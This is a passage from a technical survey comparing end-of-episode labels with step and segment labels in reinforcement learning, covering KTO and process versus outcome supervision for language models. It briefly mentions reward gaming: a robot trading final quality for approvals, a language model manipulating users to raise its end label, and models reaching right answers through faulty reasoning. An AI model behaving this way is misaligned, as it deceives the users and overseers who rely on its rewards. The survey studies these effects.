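| Total with left | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Total with right | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Suppose the learner has only gone right so far. Both candidates predict a total of 0.39, so they fit the data equally well. If the regression happens to select the false rewards, going right looks best, so the next episode again provides no evidence against them.

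Chen and colleagues prove that GOLF can get stuck in this way even though it is optimistic about values. The algorithm checks each candidate value function against the fitted rewards instead of the actual labels. One candidate, whose best action is going right, predicts a very high return and fits the false rewards at least as well as any candidate whose best action is going left. The learner therefore keeps going right and loses 0.01 per episode.

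When the learner chooses rewards and values together, the true rewards have an advantage because they fit the labels and yield a predicted 0.40 instead of 0.39. Once the data rule out the exaggerated value functions, the learner goes left, receives 0.40 and can reject the false rewards.

The example assumes that every tie is broken the wrong way, and a single random step to the left would end the problem. Efroni and colleagues also fit the rewards first, but they avoid this problem by adding a bonus or random noise to the fitted rewards.

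### A problem that is easy only with step labels

Chen and colleagues also construct a two-step task in which end labels are exponentially worse than step labels. At the first step, the learner picks one of many directions in d-dimensional space, each described by a list a of d numbers with length 1. One of these directions, v, is the best, and a·v is at most 2/3 for all the others. The choice determines the next state, and the learner then receives a second reward that depends only on this state. The rewards are

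first step: ⅓[1 + a·v + max(0, a·v − ⅔)]

second step: ⅓[1 − a·v]

The table shows what different choices earn.

| a·v | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the best direction) | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| −0.5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

With step labels, the second reward gives the learner a noisy measurement of a·v for every direction a it tries. The learner can then find v by linear regression with d unknowns, using about d²/ε² episodes. In the total, however, a·v cancels out, so every direction except v has the same average label, and the learner can only try directions one by one. The number of directions that fit into the space at this spacing grows exponentially with d. The proof uses 1.5^(d/2) of them, which is about 640 million for d = 100.

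This doesn't contradict the polynomial bound for the exploration algorithm, because that bound contains C_cov. Any log that covers every policy in this task must include all the directions, so C_cov is at least as large as their number. The guarantee is therefore exponential in d as well. Algorithms with step labels avoid this exponential dependence by using the shape of the reward functions to learn about one direction from another. The results for linear rewards in earlier sections use the same approach with end labels, but they require the total to be linear in the features. Here the only part of the total that varies is max(0, a·v − ⅔), which is zero everywhere except at v.

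Recorded data do not help either. If the log contains all the directions equally often, C(π⋆) equals the number of directions.

### When every step has to succeed

So far, the label has been a sum. In many tasks, a single mistake ruins the result, and doing well on the remaining steps doesn't make up for it. Ren and Xie model this with step rewards of 0 or 1 and a label that is their product:

label = r(s₁, a₁) · r(s₂, a₂) · … · r(s_H, a_H)

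A policy's value is then the chance that every step succeeds. Ren and Xie prove that a learner may need on the order of 2^H recorded trajectories, even with deterministic transitions and good state-action coverage.

They again use a chain with two actions per step and a log of actions chosen by coin toss. At each step one action is right and the other is wrong, as in a combination lock. With ten steps, there are 1,024 possible sequences, and only one is labelled 1. In a log of 100 trajectories, there is a 91% chance that every label is 0. The learner has then ruled out at most 100 sequences and has no information about which of the others is right. Ren and Xie's bound shows that it needs at least 256 trajectories before its average shortfall can fall to 1/8, and a direct calculation for this example gives about 2,100. For 20 steps, the bound rises to 262,144.

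With exact step labels, one trajectory would be enough, because a 0 at any step means the other action is right. If the label were the number of correct steps, about a dozen random trajectories would usually be enough. The state-action coverage is 2 in all three cases. The change-of-measure lemma doesn't help with the product, because it applies only to errors that add up over the steps.

The result depends heavily on the policy that produced the log. In this example, one success reveals the entire sequence. A policy that is right 90% of the time at each step succeeds in 35% of ten-step episodes, so the learner would need only a few of its trajectories. Chang and colleagues' robot was much closer to this case, since it could already fold most of its T-shirts before it learned from verdicts.

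### Two coefficients for other aggregation rules

The sum and the product are both aggregation rules, formulas that combine step rewards into the value of a trajectory. Ren and Xie define two coefficients to separate the tractable rules from the intractable ones. Each coefficient is the largest value, over all pairs of candidate reward functions r and r′, of a quantity that compares the two functions.

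The reward process coefficient measures how much of the difference between two reward functions disappears in the label:

κ_μ = max of [sum over steps of the average of (r − r′)²] / [average of (label under r − label under r′)²]

The averages are over the log, and κ_μ is unrelated to the κ of the logistic model. In the ten-step example, suppose two sequences differ at every step. Their step rewards then differ by 1 at all ten steps of every trajectory, so the numerator is 10. Their labels differ only if the robot plays one of the two sequences, which has probability 2/1,024. The coefficient is therefore 10 × 512 = 5,120, and in general it is at least H·2^(H−1). Ren and Xie show that the number of trajectories needed to estimate the step rewards to a given accuracy grows in proportion to this coefficient.

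The Bellman inverse coefficient, χ_μ, has the same numerator but measures how much of the difference disappears in planning. A planner works backwards, combining the reward for each step with the expected value of what follows. When rewards are summed, planning leaves the difference between two rewards unchanged, so χ_μ is 1. When they are multiplied, the planner multiplies the difference by the chance that all the remaining steps succeed. If this chance is always at least v, χ_μ is at most 1/v². A policy that is right 90% of the time completes nine further steps with probability 0.39, so the limit is about 7. For a policy that is right 50% of the time, the probability is 1/512 and the limit is about 262,000.

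If both coefficients are moderate, a generalised version of OPAC needs about

L²V⁴ · [κ_μ·H²·C(π⋆) + χ_μ·H⁴] / ε²

trajectories, where V is the largest possible label and L describes how strongly the rule reacts to a change in one step reward. This bound is loose. For the plain sum, V is H, and setting both coefficients to 1 gives a bound that grows like H⁸ instead of H⁴.

For a sum, the definition alone does not guarantee that κ_μ is 1. It can even be infinite, because moving a point of reward from one step to another leaves every total unchanged. The lemma makes this harmless, because the learner needs accurate totals, not accurate step rewards. For the product, κ_μ can overstate the difficulty because it is computed over all pairs of candidates, including pairs in which both are far from the truth. It would be about a billion for the log of the policy that is right 90% of the time, although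 a few trajectories from that log are enough to identify the answer.

The theorem also requires the learner to have the rule in advance, which is rarely the case with a human judge. The rule must work backwards through the episode, combining each step's reward u with the value v of the remaining steps as a(u)·v + b(u), where a(u) lies between 0 and 1 and both functions are continuous. The planner then needs only the expected value of the rest of the episode.

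| Rule | Combination of u and v | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | u + v | yes |
| Every step must succeed | u·v | yes, but the coefficients can be exponential |
| Exponential of the sum | exp(λu)·v | only if λu is never positive, and the coefficients can be exponential |
| Game over after the first reward of 0 or less | u + v if u > 0, otherwise u | no, because the rule jumps at 0 |
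| Best single step | the larger of u and v | no |

For very poor trajectories, the exponential rule with λ = 1 approximates the logistic rule. Under the game-over rule, an episode that earns 1, 1 and then −1 gets the same label as one that earns 0.1 at each of ten steps, so the learner can't distinguish a failure at step three from slow, steady progress.

With the best-step rule, the label may contain no information. If the last step always earns 1 and every other step earns less, every label is 1, whatever the robot did before. A judge who goes by the worst moment, as in the peak-end rule, causes the same problem. If every recorded episode includes the same serious mistake, the worst moment is the same in all of them, and that part of the judgement can't help the learner tell the other steps apart.

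## Feedback during the episode: how much it helps and when

A judge watching a robot fold a shirt could give a label after each fold, which is more than one label per episode but far fewer than one per step. Additional verdicts of "good" or "bad" can vastly reduce the number of episodes the robot needs to learn, while additional scores often barely reduce it.

### Verdicts on segments

Du and colleagues divide each episode into m segments of equal length, and the judge labels each segment as it ends. Setting m = 1 gives the usual single label at the end of the episode, and setting m = H, the number of steps in the episode, gives a label for every step. Step rewards lie between −r_max and r_max, so a segment's total reward z lies between −H·r_max/m and H·r_max/m. The label is either a verdict, which is "good" with probability σ(z), or a score, which is z plus noise. In both cases the learner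 maximises the average return of the whole episode.

SegBiTS, the algorithm for verdicts, uses Thompson sampling. It fits the step rewards by logistic regression, treating each segment as a separate observation, then adds noise and plans as before. A second version handles unknown transitions.

With known transitions, the regret of SegBiTS over N episodes is at most

exp(H·r_max/(2m)) × (a polynomial in S, A and H) × √N

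The lower bound that Du and colleagues prove has nearly the same exponential factor. For any small number c > 0 and large enough N, the worst-case regret is at least of order

exp((½ − c)·H·r_max/m) · √(SAmN)

Doubling the number of segments reduces the exponential factor in the upper bound to its square root. If the largest possible total reward is H·r_max = 8, the factor is 55 for one segment, 7.4 for two, 2.7 for four and 1.6 for eight. Most of the reduction therefore comes from the first few cuts.

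### Getting off the flat part of the curve

The exponential factor is the square root of the inverse slope of the logistic curve. The constant κ in the earlier regret bounds comes from the same inverse slope. Suppose one kind of trajectory has a total of 8, spread evenly over the episode. The table shows how dividing the trajectory into segments moves the verdicts to a steeper part of the curve. The last column gives the number of episodes the learner needs to estimate the total with a standard error of 0.5.

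| Segments | Total per segment | Chance of "good" | Inverse slope | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 99.97% | 2,983 | 11,900 |
| 2 | 4 | 98.2% | 57 | 450 |
| 4 | 2 | 88.1% | 9.5 | 150 |
| 8 | 1 | 73.1% | 5.1 | 160 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 4.3 | 270 |

With one verdict per episode, the judge rejects this trajectory about once in 3,000 attempts, so the learner can hardly distinguish a total of 8 from a total of 7. With four verdicts per episode, it needs about 1/80 as many episodes to do so.

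The gain stops at about five segments. In this model, a verdict on a short segment is as random as one on a long segment, and the errors from all segments add up in the estimate of the total. Going from 4 segments to 16 therefore quadruples the labels per episode and also nearly doubles the number of episodes needed. The factor √m in the lower bound reflects the same effect. If totals always lie between −1 and 1, one verdict per episode is best for estimating them.

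Du and colleagues ran an experiment with 100 steps per episode and r_max = 0.5, so totals could range from −50 to 50. One of five actions usually led to a state worth 0.5, and the other four usually led to a state worth −0.5. They tested between 1 and 100 segments per episode, running 30,000 episodes and repeating each setting 20 times. Regret fell steeply as the number of segments increased. The exponential factor in the bound falls from 72 billion with 1 segment to 3.5 with 20. Measured regret cannot vary that much, because a policy can lose at most about 80 points per episode.

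The best policy in this task averages about 40 points per episode, while a policy that picks the right action only 75% of the time averages about 20. A judge who gives one verdict per episode approves both almost every time. When each episode is split into 20 segments, the judge approves about 86% of the segments under the first policy and 70% under the second, a difference that a learner can detect within a few episodes.

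These results apply to the summed-reward goal. For a learner that maximises approvals, splitting the episode into segments changes the goal from having the whole episode approved to having as many segments approved as possible. With one verdict per step, the chance of approval depends only on the current state and action, so memoryless policies are again sufficient. But a robot with this goal might accept a worse shirt at the end to get more approvals along the way.

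### Why extra scores add little

One more point of return raises the average score by one point, whether the total return is 0 or 50. Scores therefore have no flat region, and cutting the episode can't move the labels to a range where they are more informative.

Scoring segments doesn't reduce the noise in the total either. Suppose the reward at each of 100 steps has a standard deviation of 0.5. A single score for the whole episode has a variance of 25. If the judge scores four segments instead, each score has a variance of 6.25, and their sum still has a variance of 25. In the regression, each segment contributes fewer visits, which makes the estimate less certain, but its score also contains less noise. Du and colleagues show that these two effects cancel. Apart from logarithmic factors, neither their upper bound nor their lower bound on regret depends on the number of segments, m, and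 this also holds when the transitions are unknown.

The experiment to test this used 3 states, 5 actions and 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. Regret was almost the same for small numbers of segments and slightly lower for large ones.

Extra scores show where in the episode the reward came from. In the earlier example, the totals of xxy, xyz and yzz left the step rewards undetermined. Scoring the first step of each trajectory would show that x is worth 1 and y is worth 0, and the totals would then determine z. Segment scores may therefore help much more when the learner has only a fixed log and can't try new trajectories to work out the missing rewards.

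The cancellation also requires the noise to come from the steps rather than the judge. Suppose the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, whatever the length of the segment. One score for the episode then has a variance of 25 + 100 = 125, but the sum of four scores has a variance of 25 + 400 = 425, so more scores make learning slower. If the standard deviation instead shrinks in proportion to the segment's length, the sum has a variance of only 25 + 25 = 50. These experiments can't show which case better describes people, because a program gave all the labels.

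Labels that are much noisier than a plain sum behave more like verdicts. In the ten-step chain from the previous section, replacing the single label of 0 or 10 with a label of 0 or 5 for each half cuts the variance of the total from about 25 to 12.5.

### Where to make the cuts

Liu and colleagues find the same contrast between verdicts and scores when rewards are linear in a list of features, so the result doesn't depend on having a small number of states. They also allow segments of different lengths, and show that their regret bound for verdicts is lowest when all segments are equally long.

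The shape of the logistic curve may explain this. If a total of 8 splits into 4 and 4, the inverse slope is 57 for each. If it splits into 7 and 1, the inverse slope is about 1,100 for the first part and 5 for the second, so most of the error comes from the first part.

Segments of equal length work well only if the reward is spread evenly over the episode. If a robot earns most of its reward in the first quarter, equal segments leave that quarter on the flat part of the curve, and shorter segments at the start would be better. Liu and colleagues leave open whether choosing the cuts based on the states and actions that occurred could improve learning. Their preference for equal segments might also come from their method of proof.

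### A combination lock that clicks

In the sum model, each step contributes to the label independently of the others. Feedback during the episode can help far more when a step counts only if all earlier steps were right. Kausik and colleagues illustrate this with a combination lock that clicks after each digit if all the digits so far are correct.

A lock with four digits and ten options per digit has 10,000 combinations. Someone who learns only at the end whether the lock opened may have to try all of them. If the lock reliably clicks when a digit is correct, they can find the first digit in at most ten tries, then keep it and vary the second. This takes at most 40 tries, or 37 if they infer the last option for a digit after the other nine produce no click. In general, for H digits with A options each, clicks reduce the maximum number of tries from A^H to A·H.

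The clicks may also be faint, so that a correct digit clicks audibly only with probability q. Silence then no longer proves that a digit is wrong, so one has to repeat each test. The table shows how many tries are enough if one repeats each test until the chance of missing a correct digit is below 1%.

| Chance of hearing a correct click | Tests per option | Clicks after every digit | Click only at the end |
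|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 40 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 7 | 280 | 70,000 |
| 10% | 44 | 1,760 | 440,000 |

Faintness slows both searches by the same factor, so the advantage of intermediate feedback remains.

Less frequent clicks still help, but the number of tries needed grows quickly with the gap between them. If a lock has H digits with A options each and clicks after every k correct digits, one has to find k digits at a time, which takes at most (H/k)·A^k tries. For 20 digits with ten options each, the maximum is 200 tries with a click after every digit, 1,000 with a click after every second digit, 400,000 with a click after every fifth, and 10²⁰ with a click only at the end.

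The lock example favours feedback during the episode for two reasons. A wrong digit never clicks, so a single click confirms that a digit is right. In the model of Kausik and colleagues, each click is also a reward. A sequence with only its first three digits right earns three rewards if the lock can click after every digit, and none if it can click only at the end, although the best policy is the same in both versions.

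### Guarantees that take the clicks into account

If the click comes only at the end, the earlier lower bound of order √(A^H·N) applies to every algorithm. A general algorithm should do much better if there is a click after every digit, but this is hard to prove.

POR-UCRL and POR-UCBVI, the two algorithms for judges with a hidden state, are model-based, meaning they estimate rewards and transitions explicitly. They fit a separate reward function for every step and don't use earlier clicks to narrow down the candidates. Once the first three digits are known, only ten combinations are possible, but the function for the fourth step still has 10,000 candidates, one for each sequence. The eluder dimension in the regret bound is therefore at least A^h at step h, which makes the bound exponential even with clicks after every digit.

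Kausik and colleagues conclude that these methods are exponentially worse than the ideal solution, but they prove this only for the methods' guarantees. On the lock, POR-UCRL does better than its guarantee because it is optimistic. Once it knows the first digit, any sequence that begins differently is certain to lose one reward, so the algorithm keeps this digit and varies the next ones. Each failed sequence then counts against one option for the earliest digit it doesn't yet know. Not counting repetitions, it fails at most about A·H times.

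GOLF, the step-reward algorithm from the previous section, is model-free. It learns a Q-function, which predicts the total future reward for each history and next action. The Bellman error is the inconsistency between the Q-function's predictions at successive steps, much like the one OPAC penalises. GOLF keeps every Q-function whose Bellman errors on past episodes are small enough, and acts on the one that predicts the highest return. Kausik and colleagues treat the whole history as the state, so the Q-function's predictions can depend on earlier digits.

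For the lock, each Q-function corresponds to one guess at the entire combination. Evidence against a first digit therefore rules out every guess that begins with it, including their predictions for the fourth step. The usual guarantee for GOLF does not reflect this because it depends on the Bellman-eluder dimension, a version of the eluder dimension for Bellman errors that treats each step separately. For the lock, this dimension is at least A^H − 2.

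Kausik and colleagues define a history-aware version of the dimension. At step h, it includes only Q-functions whose average Bellman errors at all earlier steps are at most α. If α is smaller than q, such a Q-function must have the first h − 1 digits right, leaving only A options for the next. For the four-digit lock, the dimension is then 10 instead of about 10,000. If the lock clicks only at the end, every guess is consistent up to the last step, so the restriction excludes nothing and the dimension is still at least A^H − 2.

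With p feedback times, the regret of GOLF is of order

pH·√(d·d_C·N)

where d is the history-aware dimension and d_C measures the size of the function class as before, but now for Q-functions. For ten digits with a click after each, p is 10, d is 10 and d_C is about 23, so the factor before √N is about 1,500. With a click only at the end, the lower bound has a factor of 100,000. For four digits, the corresponding factors are about 150 and 100, so the formula shows an advantage only for locks with at least five digits, although the simple search is already 250 times faster with four. The proof also contains a term that doesn't grow with N but is proportional to 1/α². Since α must be smaller than q, faint clicks make the initial phase longer.

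Kausik and colleagues expect the history-aware dimension to be smaller than the usual one in most cases, though it isn't always. They also conclude that, in practice, a single neural network should be used for the Q-function at all steps. With a separate network for each step, one network could predict that the combination begins with 7 while another predicts rewards only for combinations that begin with 3.

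### Labels every few steps

In a combination-lock task, no later step can make up for a mistake. If the score is a sum over steps, a mistake lowers it by the same amount whatever follows. In many tasks, though, later steps may repair an early mistake or make it irrelevant. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) studies how quickly the evidence of such a mistake fades and where to put intermediate checks.

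Suppose a shirt is either tidy or untidy, and each step has a 5% chance of switching it from one to the other. If a mistake makes the shirt untidy, the probability that it is tidy k steps later is 0.9^k lower than it would have been without the mistake. The number of end-of-episode labels needed to detect this difference is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Detecting a mistake made 10 steps before the end therefore takes about 8 times as many labels as detecting one made at the very end, and detecting one made 50 steps before the end takes about 38,000 times as many.

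Emadi proves a general version of this. Let η be the fraction of the statistical difference between a good and a bad step that survives each later step (0.81 in the example), and let Δ² measure this difference immediately after the step in question. To tell from the next check, k steps later, whether the step was good or bad, one needs at least

n ≥ (1 − ε)²/(η^k·Δ²)

episodes, where ε is the sum of the probabilities of the two possible errors. A check halfway through the episode halves the largest k. If every step has the same η, the best way to place m checks is at equal distances, so that the longest gap is H/(m + 1), rounded up.

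One example is a factory that makes computer chips in 50 stages, with η = 0.85, Δ² = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. Testing a finished wafer costs $10 and each intermediate check costs $50. The table applies the formula to different numbers of checks.

| Intermediate checks | Longest gap | Minimum number of wafers | Minimum cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 13,700 | $137,000 |
| 1 | 25 | 236 | $14,160 |
| 4 | 10 | 21 | $4,410 |
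| 9 | 5 | 10 | $4,600 |
| 49 | 1 | 5 | $12,300 |

A few checks save most of the money, and checking every stage costs nearly three times as much as checking every tenth. Emadi recommends the fewest checks that make the study feasible with a given number of wafers. With the example's 10,000 wafers, that is one check, at a total cost of $600,000. Judging by the table, using more checks on far fewer wafers would be much cheaper.

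Longer processes need more checks. If the number of episodes may grow only polynomially with the number of steps H, the gaps between checks can grow only like log H, so the number of checks must grow at least like H/log H. When some steps obscure the evidence more than others, the checks should be closer together around those steps. In a simulation with 20 steps, η = 0.9 and three checks, evenly spaced checks had a worst-case error 40% to 47% lower than early, late or random ones.

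#### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives a lower bound on the number of episodes needed, so meeting it may not be enough. Emadi treats a schedule that meets the bound as sufficient, but proves a matching upper bound only for specially constructed examples.

It also applies only to tests that use the labels and ignore the visible states. A robot that can see whether the shirt is tidy needs far fewer labels. It can learn without labels that tidy shirts usually stay tidy, and from a few end labels that tidy shirts pass. It can then infer that making the shirt untidy early on is a mistake. Learners that use the recorded states like this can manage with end labels, as Jia and colleagues showed for sums.

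A mistake that is hard to detect may not matter. If later steps nearly always repair the damage, the final shirt is almost as good as it would have been, and the learner loses little by ignoring the mistake. The mistake can matter more if its effect is small only because the robot usually fails later anyway. With ten remaining steps that each succeed half the time, avoiding an early mistake raises the success rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Once each of those steps succeeds 99% of the time, avoiding the same mistake raises the rate by 90 points. End labels may therefore be enough if the robot learns the last steps first.

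### What to ask the judge, and when

Each extra label may add little to a judge's time, because watching a 200-second episode takes 200 seconds whether the judge gives one label or four. But judges may lose patience if they have to answer too often, as Efroni and colleagues warn.

Intermediate labels also require a judgement before the outcome is known. Emadi mentions components that can be tested only after assembly and customers whose reaction to one contact depends on what follows. Early judgements will therefore be wrong more often, but they can still be worth having. Under the formula, a binary check that is wrong 30% of the time in either direction requires about six times as many episodes as a perfect one. With η = 0.85, such a check now is about as useful as a perfect one 11 steps later.

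Du and colleagues expect segments to be easier to judge than single actions or whole trajectories, because a person can concentrate on one piece of behaviour. Their example is a car that passes through an intersection, reverses and parks. These are natural segments, but they differ in length and in how much they contribute to the return. Cutting the drive into equal parts would suit the regret bound of Liu and colleagues, but a person might then have to judge half of a parking manoeuvre.

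Each of the three models also requires a different question. Segment feedback assumes that the judge rates only what happened in that segment, whereas the lock's click shows whether everything has been right so far. The checks in Emadi's theorems measure the shirt's present condition. Emadi also defines labels, given every k steps, that mark whether that particular step was valid. The theorems on checks don't cover these labels, because such a label need not reveal anything about earlier steps.

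Treating ratings of the current state as scores for each segment can distort the learned rewards. Suppose a good grasp of a shirt at the start of an episode is worth 2 points and nothing else in the episode matters. A judge who rates the shirt's condition after each of four segments would answer 2, 2, 2 and 2. A learner that adds these up as segment scores gets 8 instead of 2. It should use the change from one rating to the next, which gives 2, 0, 0 and 0.

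People who judge short clips seem to respond to segment regret rather than to the rewards within the clip. The regrets of all the segments add up to the regret of the whole episode, so this is less of a problem than it seems.

Rating segments separately can also reduce the distortion from the peak-end rule. In the earlier example, one episode had mistakes of severity 0, 2, 5 and 8, and the other had mistakes of severity 2, 5, 8 and 4. A judge who follows the rule gives them −8 and −6, which ranks them in the wrong order. If the same judge rates each half separately, the first episode gets −2 and −8, and the second gets −5 and −6. The totals are −10 and −11, so the episode with fewer mistakes now scores higher.

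This works only if the judge starts afresh with each segment. A judge who is still annoyed about a dropped shirt may mark down everything that follows. If the shirt falls in the first of four segments and the annoyance lowers each of the other three scores by 2 points, the robot loses 6 points for a mistake that would have lowered a single end label by 2.

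## End labels and step labels in training language models

A language model writes one token at a time, so a response is a trajectory. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, define the state as the prompt plus the text so far and the action as the next token. If a person gives one score for the whole response, the usual method puts it on the last token and gives every other token a reward of 0. Many researchers use larger steps:

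| Task | Step | End label |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | a token or a sentence | a thumbs up or down for the answer |
| Holding a conversation | one turn | the user's rating of the conversation |
| Solving a maths problem | one line of reasoning | whether the final answer is right |
| Operating a computer | a click or some typing | whether the task is done |

There are no transitions to learn, but good state-action coverage is as hard to achieve as good trajectory coverage, because the state contains all the earlier text.

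The labels don't always come from people. A program can check the final answer to a maths problem against the correct one, but checking the reasoning takes a person or another model. Many comparisons of end labels with step labels therefore also compare automatic checks with human judgement.

### KTO: learning from a thumbs up or down

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train a language model directly on responses that carry the label "desirable" or "undesirable", without comparisons and without a separate reward model. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation. For a prompt x and a response y, it defines the implied reward

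r(x, y) = log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy from before the training. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so r is a sum over steps, as in the linear reward model. The loss for a single response is

desirable: λ_D · [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

undesirable: λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the model's own responses. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much each label counts, and β sets how quickly the loss levels off. With β = 0.1, λ_D = 1, r = 20 and z₀ = 5, a desirable response has a loss of 1 − σ(1.5) = 0.18. If r and z₀ both rise by 10, the loss doesn't change, so to lower the loss the model has to make the desirable response more likely relative to its typical output. Sampling enough responses to calculate z₀ is slow, so KTO estimates it by pairing each prompt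 with the response to a different prompt in the same batch.

The reference point comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gambles. For the median person in their experiments, a gain of g dollars was worth g^0.88 and an equal loss −2.25·g^0.88. Ethayarajh and colleagues replace the powers with the logistic function, which is numerically more stable. By default they also set the weights on desirable and undesirable responses, λ_D and λ_U, to 1, which removes the greater sensitivity to losses. On most benchmarks, giving desirable responses up to 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones works best, which is the opposite of loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that people almost certainly don't judge text the way they value money.

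#### How KTO differs from the logistic model

In the logistic model of a verdict, σ(z) is the probability that the judge says "good", and the learner minimises −log σ(z) for a good response. In KTO, where z = β(r − z₀), σ(z) represents how much a person values the response, and the learner maximises σ(z) itself.

Suppose 70% of people like a response. The logistic model fits this with σ(z) = 0.7. With equal weights, KTO's average loss is

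0.7 · [1 − σ(z)] + 0.3 · σ(z) = 0.7 − 0.4 · σ(z)

This keeps falling as z increases, so KTO makes the response as likely as training allows, and would do so even if only 51% of people liked it. In general, KTO favours a response if its approval rate exceeds λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U). The weights therefore set an approval threshold, and the margin above it affects only the speed of learning. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a related result for contradictory comparisons and warn that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

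The two losses also respond differently to surprising labels. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes z up when a response is labelled "desirable".

| z | Logistic loss | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

At z = −4, the label contradicts what the model has learned so far. The logistic loss produces a large update, while KTO produces almost none. KTO's small update helps if the label is a mistake and hurts if the response is good in a way the model hasn't yet learned.

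#### Results with KTO

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the same implied reward. They split each comparison into one desirable and one undesirable response. In one experiment, a model trained with DPO solved 40.0% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and one trained with KTO solved 53.5%. KTO reached 50.0% with only one response per prompt, which halved the data. Replacing KTO's loss with the logistic loss lowered the score from 53.5% to 42.5%.

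The shape of the loss therefore mattered a lot in this experiment. But the result isn't evidence that KTO describes human judges better, because the feedback was synthetic and the test was arithmetic.

The value of the reference point is less clear. Removing it lowered the GSM8K score by 4 points, but *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) compared KTO with a similar method that fixes z₀ at 0 and found that one was clearly better on each dataset, but which one depended on the dataset. KTO also sometimes took 60% longer to train. Researchers have since applied KTO to the factual accuracy of reasoning models, in *MR-Align* (2025), and to language models that don't write from left to right, in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025).

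KTO does not assign credit to individual parts of a response. Its gradient multiplies the log-probabilities of all the tokens by the same factor, so if an answer is labelled undesirable because of one false sentence, training makes its true sentences less likely too.

### Early comparisons in mathematics

Language model researchers call training on end labels outcome supervision and training on step labels process supervision. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. For the end labels, a program checked the final answers. For the step labels, people read 1,560 of the model's solutions and marked the first major mistake in each, which gave 9,856 labels.

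The study measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. In each case, the model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a vote or a reward model selected one.

| Source of the policy's training signal | Selection among 96 solutions | Wrong answer | Wrong step despite right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer checks | vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
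| Human-written solutions | vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final-answer checks | reward model from end labels | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | reward model from end labels | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | reward model from step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward model from end labels | reward model from end labels | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Language models trained with final-answer checks got nearly as many answers right as those trained with step labels, but their reasoning was faulty more often. One solution contained the phrase "2 days in a day" and still reached the right number.

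The fourth and fifth rows differ only in the reward model, and their results are close. The rates of wrong steps are also imprecise. They are about 0.5% in both rows if both raters had to object to a step, but 8.3% and 6.5% if one objection was enough. The reward model trained on step labels started from the one trained on end labels, so it had the benefit of both kinds of label.

The reward model trained on end labels agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the end labels themselves only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a faulty step is easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a faulty step usually makes the answer wrong. In other tasks, bad behaviour such as manipulating the user may improve the end label.

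#### Harder problems and more labels

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. They trained reward models based on GPT-4 and used them to select one of many solutions to each problem, without training the model that wrote the solutions. The reward model trained on step labels selected a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 newer exam questions, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on end labels and 61.3% for a majority vote among the solutions.

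These reward models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained small reward models on identical solutions, using the large step-label model instead of people to provide labels. Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. End labels from the large model came second. Final-answer checks came last because they also accept solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

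The people labelling steps stopped at the first mistake. Both kinds of supervision therefore gave the same information about a correct solution, but for an incorrect one, step labels also showed where the mistake was. Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage of step labels to this extra information. When most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, learning that one more is wrong is of little use.

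"Let's Verify Step by Step" attributes the different result of Uesato and colleagues to the amount of data, since in its experiments a few step labels did about as well as many end labels. Labelling mainly wrong solutions that an earlier reward model had scored highly made each label about as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

In both studies, the people judging steps had information that a supervisor in the middle of a task would lack. Lightman and colleagues showed them the correct final answer, and Uesato and colleagues showed them a full reference solution.

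It is also unclear what makes a step correct. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) proposes a definition under which a solution has the right answer exactly when all its steps are correct. The end label is then the product of the step labels, which is the aggregation rule that can make end labels exponentially worse. But Uesato and colleagues found solutions with a wrong step and a right answer, which this definition rules out, so people don't apply it.

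### Human labels on parts of an answer

Wu and colleagues had people label answers to open-ended questions that were several sentences long. The labellers marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases and false or unverifiable statements, and noted whether the answer as a whole left something out. The same people also compared whole answers. Both tasks took about six minutes per question, but in that time people either marked up one answer or compared four.

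People judged 200 answers from each of two policies, one trained on each kind of feedback. The policy trained on detailed labels gave the more complete answer in 19.5% of cases and the less complete one in 9.5%. For overall quality, people preferred its answer in 30.5% of cases and the other policy's in 24.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels, because the detailed feedback also separated three kinds of error. The policy clearly improved on completeness, which had a label for the whole answer, so separating the kinds of error may have helped as much as locating them.

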